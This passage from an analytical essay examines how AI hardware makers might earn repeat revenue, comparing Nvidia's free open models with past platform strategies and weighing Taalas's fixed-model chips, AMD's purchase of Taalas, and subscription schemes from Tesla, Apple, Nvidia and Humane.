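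With a free model, the same improvement would raise the chip maker's profit from 2,025 to 2,500. It would gain 475 rather than 211, so a free model also gives a chip maker more reason to cut its production costs.

Intel and Microsoft's most serious dispute was over Native Signal Processing, which Intel promoted in the mid-1990s. PCs used separate chips for much of their sound and video. Intel wanted its processors to do this work, which would have given people a reason to buy faster processors. But Intel's software worked independently of Windows, so Microsoft saw it as a threat to its control over software standards. According to an account that Gawer and Henderson quote, Microsoft told PC makers, without informing Intel, that future versions of Windows would not support the technology. Intel later stopped investing in it.

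Intel had a very strong position in processors, and the technology was free to use, but Intel still needed Microsoft's cooperation. No model developer has that kind of power over Nvidia today, because none supplies software that every AI customer needs. The largest developers and cloud companies can still hurt Nvidia by moving their work to other chips, as several have begun to do.

### IBM, Linux and the cost of free software

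IBM supported free software from the late 1990s, although by then it depended less on selling computers. Spolsky argued on Joel on Software that IBM was becoming a consulting company. Businesses paid it to choose, install and connect their software, and they would have more money for this if the software was cheap. Linux was also useful to IBM's hardware business. IBM had developed several operating systems for its mainframes, and Evans and colleagues note that it was trying to standardise on Linux.

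IBM did not have to pay for all of Linux, because programmers around the world contributed to it. Their work accumulated, and the version sold by Red Hat grew from 9 million lines of code in 1997 to 50 million in 2003 (Evans, Hagiu and Schmalensee, *Invisible Engines*, 2006). A company that paid for an improvement one year could benefit from it for many more, as long as the code still did its job.

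Model developers can share costs and reuse earlier work too, as Nvidia does with training data and techniques. But thousands of volunteers cannot each train a small piece of a leading model in their spare time. A new generation usually needs another large, expensive training run, after which most people stop using the old weights.

Linux became a cheap, widely used operating system, but it is less clear how much IBM earned from it. Spolsky wrote in 2002 that IBM's consultants were "winning big", but he gave no figures. Red Hat also built a profitable business by selling support for Linux. IBM paid about $34 billion for Red Hat in 2019, so it had to buy part of the profit from software that it had helped to make free.

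### Sun's success with Java

Sun Microsystems made powerful computers for engineers and businesses, sold them with its own operating system, and gave away a lot of software. In the 1990s it released Java, a programming language that lets people write a program once and run it on many kinds of computer. A compiler translates the code into an intermediate form called bytecode, which each type of computer runs using a program called a virtual machine.

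Spolsky could not see how this would help a hardware company. If the same program runs on every machine, customers have less reason to buy Sun's. Sun was also trying to make software cheap by supporting Linux and giving away StarOffice, its alternative to Microsoft Office. Spolsky asked how Sun would make money once both software and hardware were commodities.

Java became one of the most widely used programming languages, but Sun's hardware business declined, and the software company Oracle bought Sun in 2010. Java was probably not the main cause, since customers could buy cheaper servers with Intel-compatible processors and run Linux or Windows on them. In their 2004 survey, Evans and colleagues describe Sun's integrated systems as competing with software from Microsoft and Novell that ran on hardware from many manufacturers. Java made it easier for customers to move between Sun's systems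 and these alternatives.

Sun had suffered from the same kind of strategy in the 1980s. It had a graphics system called NeWS, which it hoped would become the standard for powerful desktop computers. Its rival DEC funded a free alternative, the X Window System, and lent engineers to the project. *Laws of Tech* quotes Eric Raymond's book on open-source software, *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, as saying that DEC wanted to "reset the competition" so that companies would compete mainly on hardware, where DEC was strong. X became the standard, but this didn't save DEC either, and Compaq bought it in 1998.

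The lesson for Nvidia is that a free product can be very popular and still do little for the company that paid for it. Java let the same software run on different makes of computer, and Sun could not charge more for its machines once cheaper ones ran that software well enough. An open-weight model does not work across different makes of chip by itself, but programs such as vLLM and llama.cpp make this possible. As these programs improve, a popular Nemotron model will do less for Nvidia in particular. Nvidia's profit margins are still high, so its customers evidently do not yet see other chips as equivalent.

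### Android and Google Photos

Google made better use of Java than Sun did. It chose Java as the main language for Android apps, and in 2008 it began giving Android, its phone operating system, to manufacturers. Google earns money from advertising when people search on their phones and takes a share of what they spend in its app store. *Laws of Tech* mentions that Epic Games expected to save more than $50 million a year by distributing *Fortnite* outside that store.

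Android made phones cheaper by giving manufacturers a good operating system without a licence fee. It also left many manufacturers competing with nearly identical products. Google kept control of the scarce parts. Manufacturers can use the basic Android software freely, but they need permission to include Google's app store. Sun had no equivalent for Java to bring customers back to its computers.

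Google also competes with some Android app developers. In 2015 it released Google Photos, a free app for storing and editing pictures. The theory of the squeeze suggests that makers of other photography apps would then invest less. Forderer, Kude and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* They followed a random sample of 6,620 apps and compared the photography apps affected by Google's entry with similar apps that were unaffected.

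The affected apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update, and their developers also released more new photography apps. Forderer and colleagues think Google Photos drew attention to photography apps in general, leading some people to try other ones. They found little evidence that developers were racing to keep up with Google. The effect was strongest for larger developers with a wider range of products.

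The study is good evidence that a dominant company can enter a market without stopping innovation there. But it measured updates and new releases rather than profits, and a developer might release more updates while earning less. An app is also much cheaper to improve than an AI model. A developer can update a photography app in a few weeks and see whether people like it, while a company planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training has much more to lose if Nvidia releases a free model first. The attention that a dominant company brings to a market may also matter less in AI, since companies that buy AI services already know the main closed models.

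### Conditions for keeping the profit

Microsoft, Intel and Google each made something cheap while keeping another part that customers needed and competitors could not easily supply. IBM's PC had only one such part, the ROM-BIOS, and Compaq copied it for $1 million. Nvidia is better protected than IBM was, because a competitive AI chip and its software cost far more to design and TSMC has limited capacity to manufacture such chips. But Google and Amazon can afford to design their own, and they have enough computing work to keep the chips in use.

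It also matters whether the free product makes the company's own product easier to replace. PCI and USB raised demand for PCs without making Intel's processors easier to replace, whereas Java helped Sun's customers leave. Free models can bring Nvidia new customers but also make it easier to move work to AMD's chips. Which effect is stronger will depend largely on the software for running models, and much less on how good the models are.

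The biggest difference between AI models and the earlier products is their cost over time. Microsoft paid $50,000 for the original DOS and improved it for many years, and computers still use USB three decades after Intel helped design it. Nvidia's models may be out of date within two years, but its sales are large enough to pay for replacements. A smaller hardware company that copied the strategy would have similar training costs but far fewer chips to spread them over.

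Models go out of date quickly, which is a problem for a company that gives them away. But if a company builds models into the hardware it sells, each better model could give customers a reason to buy new hardware.

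## The case for chips with one model built in permanently

Some commentators think fixed-model chips could bring customers back every year or two. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has shown that such a chip can work. Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded the company in 2023, and AMD completed its purchase of it in November 2026.

In The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026), Ljubisa Bajic explained that the founders originally wanted to remove the barrier between a chip's memory and its processor. They saw building the model into the circuits as the only way to do that on a predictable schedule, and repeat sales were not part of their original aim.

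### The delay in ordinary chips

A GPU keeps a model's weights in separate memory chips beside the processor. To produce each token, it has to fetch every weight the model uses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Nvidia's H200 can fetch about 4,800 gigabytes a second, enough to read the whole model and produce a token for a single user at most about 300 times a second, however fast the chip calculates.

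The calculations take much less time. Each weight needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the whole model needs about 16 billion. The H200 can do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second, enough for about 60,000 tokens. With one user, its calculating circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, his statement for the company's launch in February 2026, Bajic traces the delay to how memory is made. DRAM, a cheap, dense kind of memory, needs a different manufacturing process from processors, so it has to go on separate chips. Fetching data from those chips is thousands of times slower than using memory on the processor itself. GPU makers reduce the delay with high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which are expensive and come from very few suppliers.

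### Weights in the wiring

Taalas stores each weight where the chip uses it. Its chips contain mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents the factory fixes permanently in the pattern of metal wiring it prints. According to Bajic, a single transistor can both hold a 4-bit weight and multiply by it.

He would not tell The Next Platform how this works, but one of the company's patent applications suggests a likely method. A model multiplies each input number by thousands of weights, but a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so there are only 16 possible answers. The chip could calculate those answers once and put them on 16 wires. Each weight's transistor would then connect to the wire with the right answer. The transistor for a weight of 5, for example, would connect to the wire that carries 15 when the input is 3.

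This saves a lot of space. SRAM, the rewritable memory used on processors, normally needs six transistors per bit, or 24 for a 4-bit weight, and the chip still needs separate circuits for multiplication.

The company's first chip, the HC1, has Llama 3.1 8B built in. It measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once, and has 53 billion transistors. TSMC makes it with a 6-nanometre process, which is older than those used for the latest AI chips. An HC1 card uses about 200 watts, and a ten-card server uses 2,500 watts.

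The HC1 does not use high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging or liquid cooling. That could be as valuable to a chip maker as its speed, because the company would not have to compete with Nvidia for the scarcest parts of a GPU.

### What the owner can still change

The HC1 also has some SRAM, which lets the owner change the size of the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account at once) and add small sets of extra weights called low-rank adapters, or LoRAs.

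An adapter works alongside the fixed weights. Suppose one part of the model multiplies 4,096 inputs by a 4,096 × 4,096 grid of about 16.8 million fixed weights. A rank-16 adapter sends the same inputs through two narrow grids, 4,096 × 16 and then 16 × 4,096, and adds the result to the output of the fixed weights. The two grids together have 131,072 weights, less than 1% as many as the original. Adapters can change a model's style or make it better at a narrow task, but they are too small to turn Llama 3.1 into a much more capable model.

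The context window is a tighter limit. As a model reads text, it saves intermediate results for each token to avoid recalculating them. Llama 3.1 8B saves about 65,000 numbers per token. At 8 bits each, 10,000 tokens of context would take up about 650 megabytes. Storing that much in SRAM would take roughly 31 billion transistors, well over half of the HC1's total. Llama 3.1's full 128,000-token context would need about 400 billion. dust42, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, judged the chip suitable for work that needs less than 10,000 tokens of context, which is consistent with these figures. The chip could easily handle a short voice command, but not a long contract or a large computer program.

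The HC1's version of Llama is also less accurate than the original. When Taalas began designing the chip, the industry had no standard low-precision format for weights, so the company invented a 3-bit one and combined it with 6-bit weights. Each 3-bit weight has to be rounded to one of only eight values. Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations" compared with the same model on a GPU. He says the second generation will fix this by using a standard 4-bit format.

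### A new model in two months

Designing and manufacturing a new chip for every model would normally be too slow and expensive. A factory builds a chip in layers, with the transistors at the bottom and the metal wiring above, and prints each layer's pattern through a stencil called a mask. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that Taalas changes only two of more than 100 layers to build in a new model. Both are metal layers, so the transistors stay the same and the company can reuse nearly all of the masks.

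Software does most of the remaining design work. According to *Taalas is replacing programmable GPUs* (2026), turning a set of weights into a chip design takes about a week. Taalas says the whole process, from receiving the weights to having working cards, takes two months.

Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice-president of products, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as having the company make chips for it in reasonable volumes. By that estimate, a developer that spent $300 million on training would pay about $3 million for the chips.

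Chip companies have tried something similar before. In the early 2000s LSI Logic sold RapidChip, a partly finished chip that it could adapt to a customer's design by changing the metal layers. It was meant to be cheaper to design than a fully custom chip and cheaper to make in volume than an FPGA, a chip that customers can rewire after they buy it. *Structured Asic Dies... Again* (McLellan, 2014) describes how this idea repeatedly failed. Taalas has an advantage over LSI Logic because all its customers need the same kind of calculation, and many could share a chip design if they use the same model.

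The two-month figure has not yet been tested publicly. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noticed that the model in the HC1 was from July 2024, about 19 months before the chip's launch, and guessed that Taalas had a long lead time. Some of that delay must have come from designing the first 98 or so layers, which Taalas will not have to repeat for each model. Its second model would be a fairer test. Bajic expected to have a mid-sized reasoning model in the company's labs by spring 2026. But in August, Kwon (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수*, reported only that Taalas had developed the chip for the small Llama model and was preparing products for larger ones.

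### Speed for one user and total output

Taalas says the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The analyst Karl Freund got 14,357 in his own test, about 16% lower. At either speed, the chip produces a page of text in less than a tenth of a second.

The size of the HC1's speed advantage depends on the chip Taalas compares it with. SiliconANGLE cites the company's claim that the HC1 is 73 times faster than Nvidia's H200. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* reports a much smaller advantage over a newer Nvidia chip. The newsletter The Kaitchup, in *Taalas HC1*, compares it with Cerebras, which also keeps weights in memory on the processor. The other chips' speeds in this table are calculated from those multiples.

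| Compared with | Tokens per second for one user | HC1's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | about 233 | 73 times |
| Nvidia B200 | about 600 | 28 times |
| Cerebras | about 2,100 | 8 times |

According to Taalas' *Products* page, Taalas measured the B200 and its own chip, and the figures for Cerebras and other specialised chips came from Artificial Analysis.

These multiples don't measure how much cheaper the HC1 is, because a GPU rarely serves one person at a time. Once it has fetched a weight from memory, it can use that weight to calculate the next token for 100 people almost as easily as for one. Each person waits a little longer, but the total output is many times higher. The 73-fold figure compares the HC1 with an H200 serving one person at a time, which is about the least efficient way to run it.

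Nvidia has reported a total output of nearly 12,000 tokens a second from one H200 running Llama 2 13B, an older model that needs about 60% more calculation per token than Llama 3.1 8B. With many users, an H200 running Llama 3.1 8B might therefore produce as many tokens as an HC1, if the HC1 handles one request at a time. The HC1's card uses about 200 watts and an H200 can use 700, which suggests the HC1 would still use about 70% less electricity, though the two companies tested their chips under different conditions.

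The Kaitchup puts the HC1's cost at $0.0075 per million tokens and notes that Cerebras charges $0.10 for the same model. This compares one company's cost with another's price, which also has to cover idle time, staff and profit. At 17,000 tokens a second, an HC1 produces 61 million tokens an hour, so The Kaitchup's cost figure works out to about 46 cents an hour. If that figure assumes the chip is always busy, and customers actually keep it busy a tenth of the time, the cost rises to about 7.5 cents per million tokens, not far below Cerebras's price.

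Idle time is a bigger problem for a fixed-model chip than for a GPU. When demand for one model falls, a cloud company can load a different one onto its GPUs the same day, but it can't do that with an HC1.

Very fast answers are valuable in themselves. A programmer who waits several minutes for a coding model could try many more ideas if each took a second. A voice assistant could search a person's notes, check the result and reply without a noticeable pause. A small model might also avoid some mistakes by producing ten answers and choosing the best, if it has a reliable way to check them.

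### Chips for larger models

The HC1's model is too small for much of the work people now give to AI. In 2024 Taalas promised that a single chip would hold an entire large model and that its approach could make AI 1,000 times cheaper (EDACafe, 2024). At launch, Bajic made the more modest claim that the HC1 cost a twentieth as much to build as the fastest existing systems and used a tenth of the power.

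The second-generation chip, HC2, should hold about 20 billion weights, two and a half times as many as HC1. Bajic planned to use it for a leading model by winter 2026. Leading models are too large for one chip, so Taalas would divide the model among many. Each chip would hold a few of the model's layers and pass its results to the next chip. Relatively little data has to travel between the chips, so ordinary server connections are fast enough.

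Taalas has simulated this arrangement for DeepSeek R1. It expects 30 chips to generate about 12,000 tokens a second for each user, at a cost of 7.6 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million when it released the model, so there would be a lot of room for profit if the simulation is right. Each of the 30 chips would have to hold about 22 billion weights, slightly more than Kharya's figure for the new generation. The Next Platform guessed that the model would need around 35 chips.

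Each of those chips would hold different weights, so Taalas would need 30 pairs of custom layers instead of one. The operator would also need 30 kinds of spare chips, because the model cannot run if any chip is missing. A GPU owner avoids both problems because H200s are interchangeable, and eight of them have enough memory for R1 at 8 bits per weight.

R1 is also awkward to build into circuits because it is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. A GPU stores the unused weights in relatively cheap memory. On a fixed-model chip, they take up transistors that could otherwise be calculating, although some of those transistors may be processing other users' requests.

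Kharya said even a model with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, one trillion would take 50 chips and two trillion would take 100, so he must have been assuming denser future chips. For now, the technology suits small and mid-sized models much better than the largest ones.

### The argument for repeat sales

*Taalas is replacing programmable GPUs* argues that the two-month turnaround makes a "'seasonal' hardware cycle" possible. A company could adapt a leading model in the spring and have thousands of chips running it by summer. As with clothing, the old product would still work when a new one arrived, but some customers would want to replace it anyway.

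The Substack essay *AI baked into silicon* applies the idea to consumer gadgets, such as AI glasses from Meta or the wearable device that OpenAI is developing with the designer Jony Ive. A built-in model would work without a network connection and use less battery power. Buyers would be stuck with the model they got, which the essay says is good for the manufacturer because it creates "a reason for people to buy a new and better device the next year". Some people expect phone makers to do the same, since few customers still upgrade for a new camera.

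A company that earns $300 on each device would increase its profit from a customer from $75 to $150 a year if the customer replaced the device every two years instead of every four. That gain disappears if customers who expect to replace the device sooner will pay only enough to leave the company with $150 on each sale. Economists have studied for decades whether customers will accept shorter-lived durable goods at all.

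A phone would need a much smaller chip than the HC1, but power might not be the main obstacle. The HC1 uses about 0.012 joules per token. If its power use fell in proportion to its speed, it would need about 0.6 watts to produce 50 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. Actual power use would be higher, because some current leaks even when a chip is idle.

Finding space in a phone is harder. If an HC2 with 20 billion weights is the same size as the HC1, a model with 3 billion would take up about 120 square millimetres, roughly as much as a phone's main processor. A manufacturer would have to add that silicon to a phone whose processor can already run a model of that size, though more slowly.

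Servers are a more natural place to start because the HC1 comes on a card that fits a standard slot. An operator can replace the card and keep the rest of the machine. Dust42 estimates that the silicon costs about $20 per billion weights, or around $160 for an HC1, before the cost of faulty chips, packaging and testing. If the finished cards sell for a few hundred dollars, a business might readily replace them every year. The same approach could work at home with a cartridge that plugs into a computer, like the ones once sold for game consoles.

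### Customers who do not need a newer model

Fixed-model chips are most attractive for work that stays the same, but customers who do that work have the least reason to buy again. A company that uses a model to transcribe phone calls or sort invoices can test it once and keep using it unchanged. A washing machine that takes spoken instructions does not need a model with information about recent events or better mathematical ability. If the model is good enough when the machine is bought, it will probably be good enough for the life of the machine.

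Computers already have fixed circuits for decoding video. These circuits are fast, use little power, and stay in use for years because video formats change slowly. A chip for speech recognition could follow the same pattern. Manufacturers would sell one with each new device, but few owners would replace a working device to get a slightly better chip.

Some people believe that even general-purpose models will stay useful much longer than they do now. In a forum thread also titled *Taalas HC1*, one commenter guesses that a model as good as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 would be useful for 5 or perhaps 10 years, arguing that most recent improvement has come from the software around the models. That seems more plausible for simple tasks that older models already do well than for difficult work such as programming, where it seems too optimistic because newer models can complete tasks that older ones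 could not.

The Next Platform also argues that models are becoming more permanent, because major releases are getting further apart and users have become attached to particular models. Many OpenAI customers complained, for example, when the company moved them to GPT-5. A developer might therefore order a few hundred thousand or even a few million chips for one model. This is a good argument for buying a fixed-model chip, but it also makes it less likely that buyers will soon need another.

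A seller of fixed-model chips needs models to improve at a moderate pace. If they improve too quickly, customers will worry that a chip will be out of date before it has paid for itself, but if they improve too slowly, customers will have little reason to replace the chips they have. The best customers would be those, such as a large coding service, that have enough work to recover a chip's cost within months and strongly want the newest model. But those customers also tend to want the biggest models, which are the hardest to build into chips.

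The seller could still grow without replacing any chips, because a customer with more calls to transcribe needs more of them. But a maker of programmable chips benefits from this growth too.

### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August 2026 that it had agreed to buy Taalas, but didn't give a price. The deal closed on 17 November. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료* (Park, 2026) cites a quarterly report in which AMD valued the deal at about $2.9 billion in cash and shares. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions that Taalas has yet to meet, so AMD has committed about $1.5 billion. Taalas had raised $219 million and spent only $30 million of it to produce the HC1, with a team of about two dozen people.

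AMD plans to add the technology to its future AI chips and to build systems that combine it with Instinct, its line of GPUs. The announcement is about speed and efficiency. It does not mention customers replacing their chips more often or commit AMD to selling a chip that can run only one model. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* suggests that AMD also wanted the two-month design process and the engineers, several of whom had worked at AMD. AMD could use both to make other kinds of specialised chip.

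AMD did not explain how a combined system would divide the work. New models might run on GPUs first, with the most popular ones built into chips once it is clear customers will keep using them. The GPUs could also handle requests that are too long for the fixed chips. If a built-in model became outdated, the customer would lose the use of only part of the system, which makes the purchase less risky. AMD would also have something to sell to customers who were not yet ready to replace their GPUs.

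AMD could sell chips with a built-in model without training one itself, because many open-weight licences, including the one for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, allow anyone to build the model into a product. AMD could put Nvidia's model in its chips and keep all of the hardware revenue, since nobody could run that copy on another company's chip.

Nvidia is also combining GPUs with faster specialised chips, but it has kept the specialised chips programmable. In December 2025 it reportedly paid $20 billion to license technology from the chip company Groq, whose chips store weights in SRAM. Nvidia now sells Groq 3 LPX, a system that generates tokens quickly, alongside its Vera Rubin GPUs, which handle training and long prompts. SRAM takes up far more space than the wiring in a Taalas chip, so Nvidia needs more silicon to hold the same model, but its customers can load a new model without buying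 new chips.

AMD is keeping that option open too. In July 2026 it agreed to put Cerebras chips, which are also programmable, into its systems by the end of the year. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at an event that month that no single chip was best for everything. Kwon reports that she still expected GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can run new models as they appear.

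## The case for updatable devices paid for by subscription

The maker of a fixed-model chip hopes each new model will bring customers back for a new machine. A company that sells programmable hardware cannot rely on this, but it can update its customers' existing machines for a monthly or yearly fee. Companies have tried this with cars, data centres and a wearable gadget. Whether it makes money depends a lot on where the model runs.

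### The cost of each answer

When a device sends a question to a model in the cloud, the device's seller usually pays for the computing. If a company makes a $100 profit on a device and then pays $4 a month for the owner's cloud use, the profit is gone after 25 months, and the company loses money each month the owner keeps using the device. A model on the device avoids nearly all of this expense, because the owner supplies the chip and the electricity.

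The table shows the profit on an average device if people keep it for four years.

| Arrangement | Fees | Cloud cost | Profit, including $100 from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, no fee | $0 | $192 | −$92 |
| Cloud model, no fee, cost halves every year | $0 | $90 | $10 |
| Cloud model for everyone, one owner in five pays $10 a month | $96 | $192 | $4 |
| Cloud model, every owner pays $10 a month | $480 | $192 | $388 |
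| Model on the device, no fee | $0 | $0 | $100 |

If the cost halves every year, the cloud bill never reaches $100, however long people keep the device. The seller could then offer the service free for life. But this assumes that people keep using the device in the same way. An assistant that becomes able to carry out long tasks may need many times as many tokens as one that answers short questions.

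Costs also vary widely between customers around the $4 average. Somebody who uses five times as much computing as the average customer costs the seller $20 a month, so a $10 fee leaves a loss. Sellers can limit use to avoid this. Plaud, which makes a small voice recorder, has given buyers 300 minutes of transcription a month and charged them for more. Rabbit accepted the risk of heavy use in 2024, when it sold its R1 voice assistant for $199 with no monthly fee, even though the device relied on cloud models.

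A model on the device still costs money to develop and test, but that cost doesn't rise with each question users ask. A $20 million update would cost 40 cents per device for a company with 50 million devices in use and $200 per device for a company with 100,000. Updates therefore favour companies that have already sold a lot of hardware.

A monthly fee is also harder to justify when the model runs on the owner's chip. Suppose the device's original model is worth $5 a month to its owner and an updated one is worth $8. If the original keeps working without a subscription, the owner will pay at most $3 a month for the update. The seller could charge up to $8 by switching the model off when payments stop, but the owner would then be paying for access that costs the seller almost nothing to provide. A subscription for updates or extra services is easier to defend, though it may bring in less.

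### Phones with AI included in the price

Apple and Samsung have mostly avoided charging for AI. Apple introduced Apple Intelligence in October 2024 at no extra cost to owners of recent devices. A model with about 3 billion weights runs on the device, and larger models on servers handle harder requests. Apple also lets app developers use the on-device model without paying for each request, which would be expensive for Apple if the model ran in the cloud.

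In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple would base its next models on Google's Gemini. Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. For a company with 500 million suitable phones in use, that fee would come to $2 per phone per year, before server costs. A small company could not match that cost per device.

Samsung seemed more likely to introduce a fee. When it launched Galaxy AI in January 2024, it stated in the small print that the features would be free until the end of 2025. Samsung later said that the basic features would stay free, but kept the option to charge for more advanced ones.

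Neither company could easily charge for writing help or photo editing, because phone owners can use ChatGPT or Gemini for free. People who want more can pay OpenAI or Google directly, so the recurring income from AI on a phone may go to a model developer. Apple can afford to forgo that income because it already earns about a quarter of its revenue from services such as storage and its app store, so it can treat AI as one more reason to own an iPhone.

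### Tesla's monthly fee

Tesla has gone much further than the phone makers. Its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver has to supervise it. The software runs on a computer in the car, so Tesla doesn't pay a cloud company each time someone uses it.

Until February 2026, Tesla customers in the United States could buy Full Self-Driving (FSD) for $8,000 or rent it for $99 a month. Tesla then ended the one-time purchase, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). At $99 a month, a subscriber takes nearly seven years to pay $8,000.

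Tesla therefore gets less from each customer at first and needs more customers to make up for it. If 10 of 100 car buyers had paid $8,000 each, Tesla would have received $80,000. A subscriber who stays for three years pays $3,564, so 23 of the 100 would have to subscribe for that long to bring in as much.

The Driven (2026) reports that, by Tesla's own count, the number of FSD users rose from 400,000 in 2021 to 1.1 million in 2025, or 12.4% of all the cars Tesla had delivered. By the end of September 2026 it had reached 1.74 million, as 刘 reports in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展* (2026). Tesla thus added almost as many users in nine months as in the previous four years. In North America, more than 75% of new cars delivered in the third quarter of 2026 had FSD.

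These totals include people who bought FSD outright and won't pay for it again. Stumpf, in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers*, puts revenue at just over $65 million a month in mid-2026, when Tesla counted 1.48 million users. If all of that revenue came from people paying $99 a month, only about 660,000 users, or 44%, were paying subscribers.

At that rate FSD brings in about $195 million a quarter, or 0.7% of Tesla's revenue. It matters more to profit, because an extra subscriber costs Tesla little. Tesla's operating profit in the September quarter was $718 million. 刘 reports that the company gave FSD subscriptions as one reason its margin on cars improved. However, Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development that quarter, some of it on the software.

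Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has a personal reason to push for subscriptions, because part of his pay depends on Tesla reaching 10 million of them. At $99 a month, 10 million subscriptions would bring Tesla nearly $12 billion a year, about a tenth of its current revenue.

### Nvidia's software licences

Nvidia sells data centres a similar arrangement called AI Enterprise, which combines support with software that includes the NIM packages for running models. Customers pay for tested software and for help when it fails.

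Nvidia's *Pricing* page lists several alternatives to the one-year licence:

| Licence | List price per GPU | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| Five years | $18,000 | $3,600 |
| Permanent, with five years of support | $22,500 | – |
| By the hour, in a public cloud | $1 an hour | $8,760 if it runs all year |

The hourly licence is cheaper for a GPU that runs less than about half the time. Schools and approved start-ups pay a quarter of the list price for the other licences. Nvidia requires a licence for every GPU in a server that hosts the software, so licensing a server with eight GPUs costs $36,000 a year at the one-year price.

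Nvidia also includes the five-year licence with some of its GPUs, such as the H200 NVL. The software then helps sell the chip, and Nvidia won't receive a separate payment for the software until the five years are over.

Nvidia does not report its software revenue separately, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. When customers pay in advance, Nvidia records the money as deferred revenue and counts it as revenue only as it provides the product or service. Most of the deferred revenue is customer advances, and the rest comes mainly from hardware and software support, cloud services, and licence and development agreements. The table uses figures from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and from its report for the July 2026 quarter (Nvidia, 2026).

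| Period | Total revenue | Revenue from support, cloud services and licences paid in advance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2025 | $130.5bn | about $0.9bn | 0.7% |
| Year to January 2026 | $215.9bn | about $1.5bn | 0.7% |
| Six months to July 2026 | $177.8bn | about $0.9bn | 0.5% |

The estimate includes hardware support but excludes software revenue that Nvidia did not first record as deferred. It is probably too low. In August 2024, Nvidia told investors that software, online services and support would approach $2 billion a year by the end of that financial year, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. That was about 1.7% of its sales at the time.

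But even if this income had quadrupled to $8 billion a year since then, it would be less than 2% of Nvidia's sales at the October 2026 rate. A million GPUs at the full one-year price would bring in $4.5 billion, or about 1% of those sales.

Software can be important even when its share is small. In The Next Platform's *Post-Earnings Insight With Nvidia CFO Colette Kress*, the interviewer said that a database licence can cost ten times as much as the hardware it runs on, while Nvidia had given its software away with its chips for years and was only now starting to charge. Kress called this "a really good summary" and said Nvidia had written the software to help companies move to its kind of computing. Customers therefore pay for much of it through the price of the chip.

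### Nvidia's rented computing

Nvidia has also tried to earn repeat income by renting out computing. In 2023 it launched DGX Cloud, which let companies such as banks and drug makers book computing time directly from Nvidia. Nvidia didn't own most of the data centres, so it rented its chips back from Amazon and other cloud companies and resold the time to customers, including the drug company Amgen.

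DGX Cloud put Nvidia in competition with its biggest customers. The Decoder's *Nvidia rumored to focus DGX Cloud on own research* says Nvidia spent about $13 billion renting the chips, but demand stayed low, partly because traditional cloud companies charged less. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly backs away* adds that Nvidia later moved the DGX Cloud team into its main engineering group to focus on internal research. Both articles rely on reporting by The Information, and Nvidia has denied any change of strategy.

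Nvidia's accounts fit the reports better than the denial. At the end of July 2026, Nvidia had committed to pay cloud companies $29 billion, which it said was for research on its open models, including Nemotron, and on software for self-driving vehicles. Nvidia now rents computing mainly to make free models.

Nvidia may also earn repeat income from the cloud through its agreements with some specialised AI cloud companies that buy its equipment. If certain conditions are met, it will receive a share of what these companies earn from other customers. Nvidia would then be paid again for chips it had already sold, without running a cloud service or finding the customers itself. It has not said how much it expects to receive.

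### Humane's AI Pin

The start-up Humane charged for both the device and the service, and still failed within a year. Its founders, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, had worked at Apple and hoped to replace the smartphone. Their AI Pin, a small computer worn on clothing, answered spoken questions, took photographs, made calls and projected text onto the wearer's hand.

Humane began shipping the Pin in April 2024. Windows Central gives the price as $700, plus a $24 monthly subscription for a phone number, mobile data and the AI service. The first year cost nearly $1,000, and most buyers still needed a phone.

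In theory, the subscription solved the problem of cloud costs. But the Pin worked badly: TechPowerUp describes software so slow that simple tasks became a chore, and almost every reviewer criticised it. According to Consumer Reports' *Should Humane's Asset Sale Orphan an IoT Device?*, customers were at one point returning more Pins than Humane was selling. People who return a device also stop paying the monthly fee.

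Humane had raised more than $230 million from investors. Even if the whole $24 monthly fee had been profit, about 800,000 people would have had to subscribe for a year to bring in that much. A subscription can cover the cost of serving each customer and still leave a company far short of what it spent developing the product.

On 18 February 2025 HP agreed to buy much of Humane for $116 million. Fortune (2025) reported that the deal included most of the employees, the patents and the software, but not the Pin business. Humane stopped selling the Pin immediately and gave owners ten days before it shut down the servers.

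After 28 February the Pin could no longer make calls, send messages or answer questions. Tom's Guide's *The Humane AI Pin is officially dead* reported that Humane told owners to download their photographs, videos and notes before then. Stuff (2025) noted that some functions would still work, "but not much". The Pin could show its battery level, for example. TechSpot called the devices "essentially bricked", meaning almost useless.

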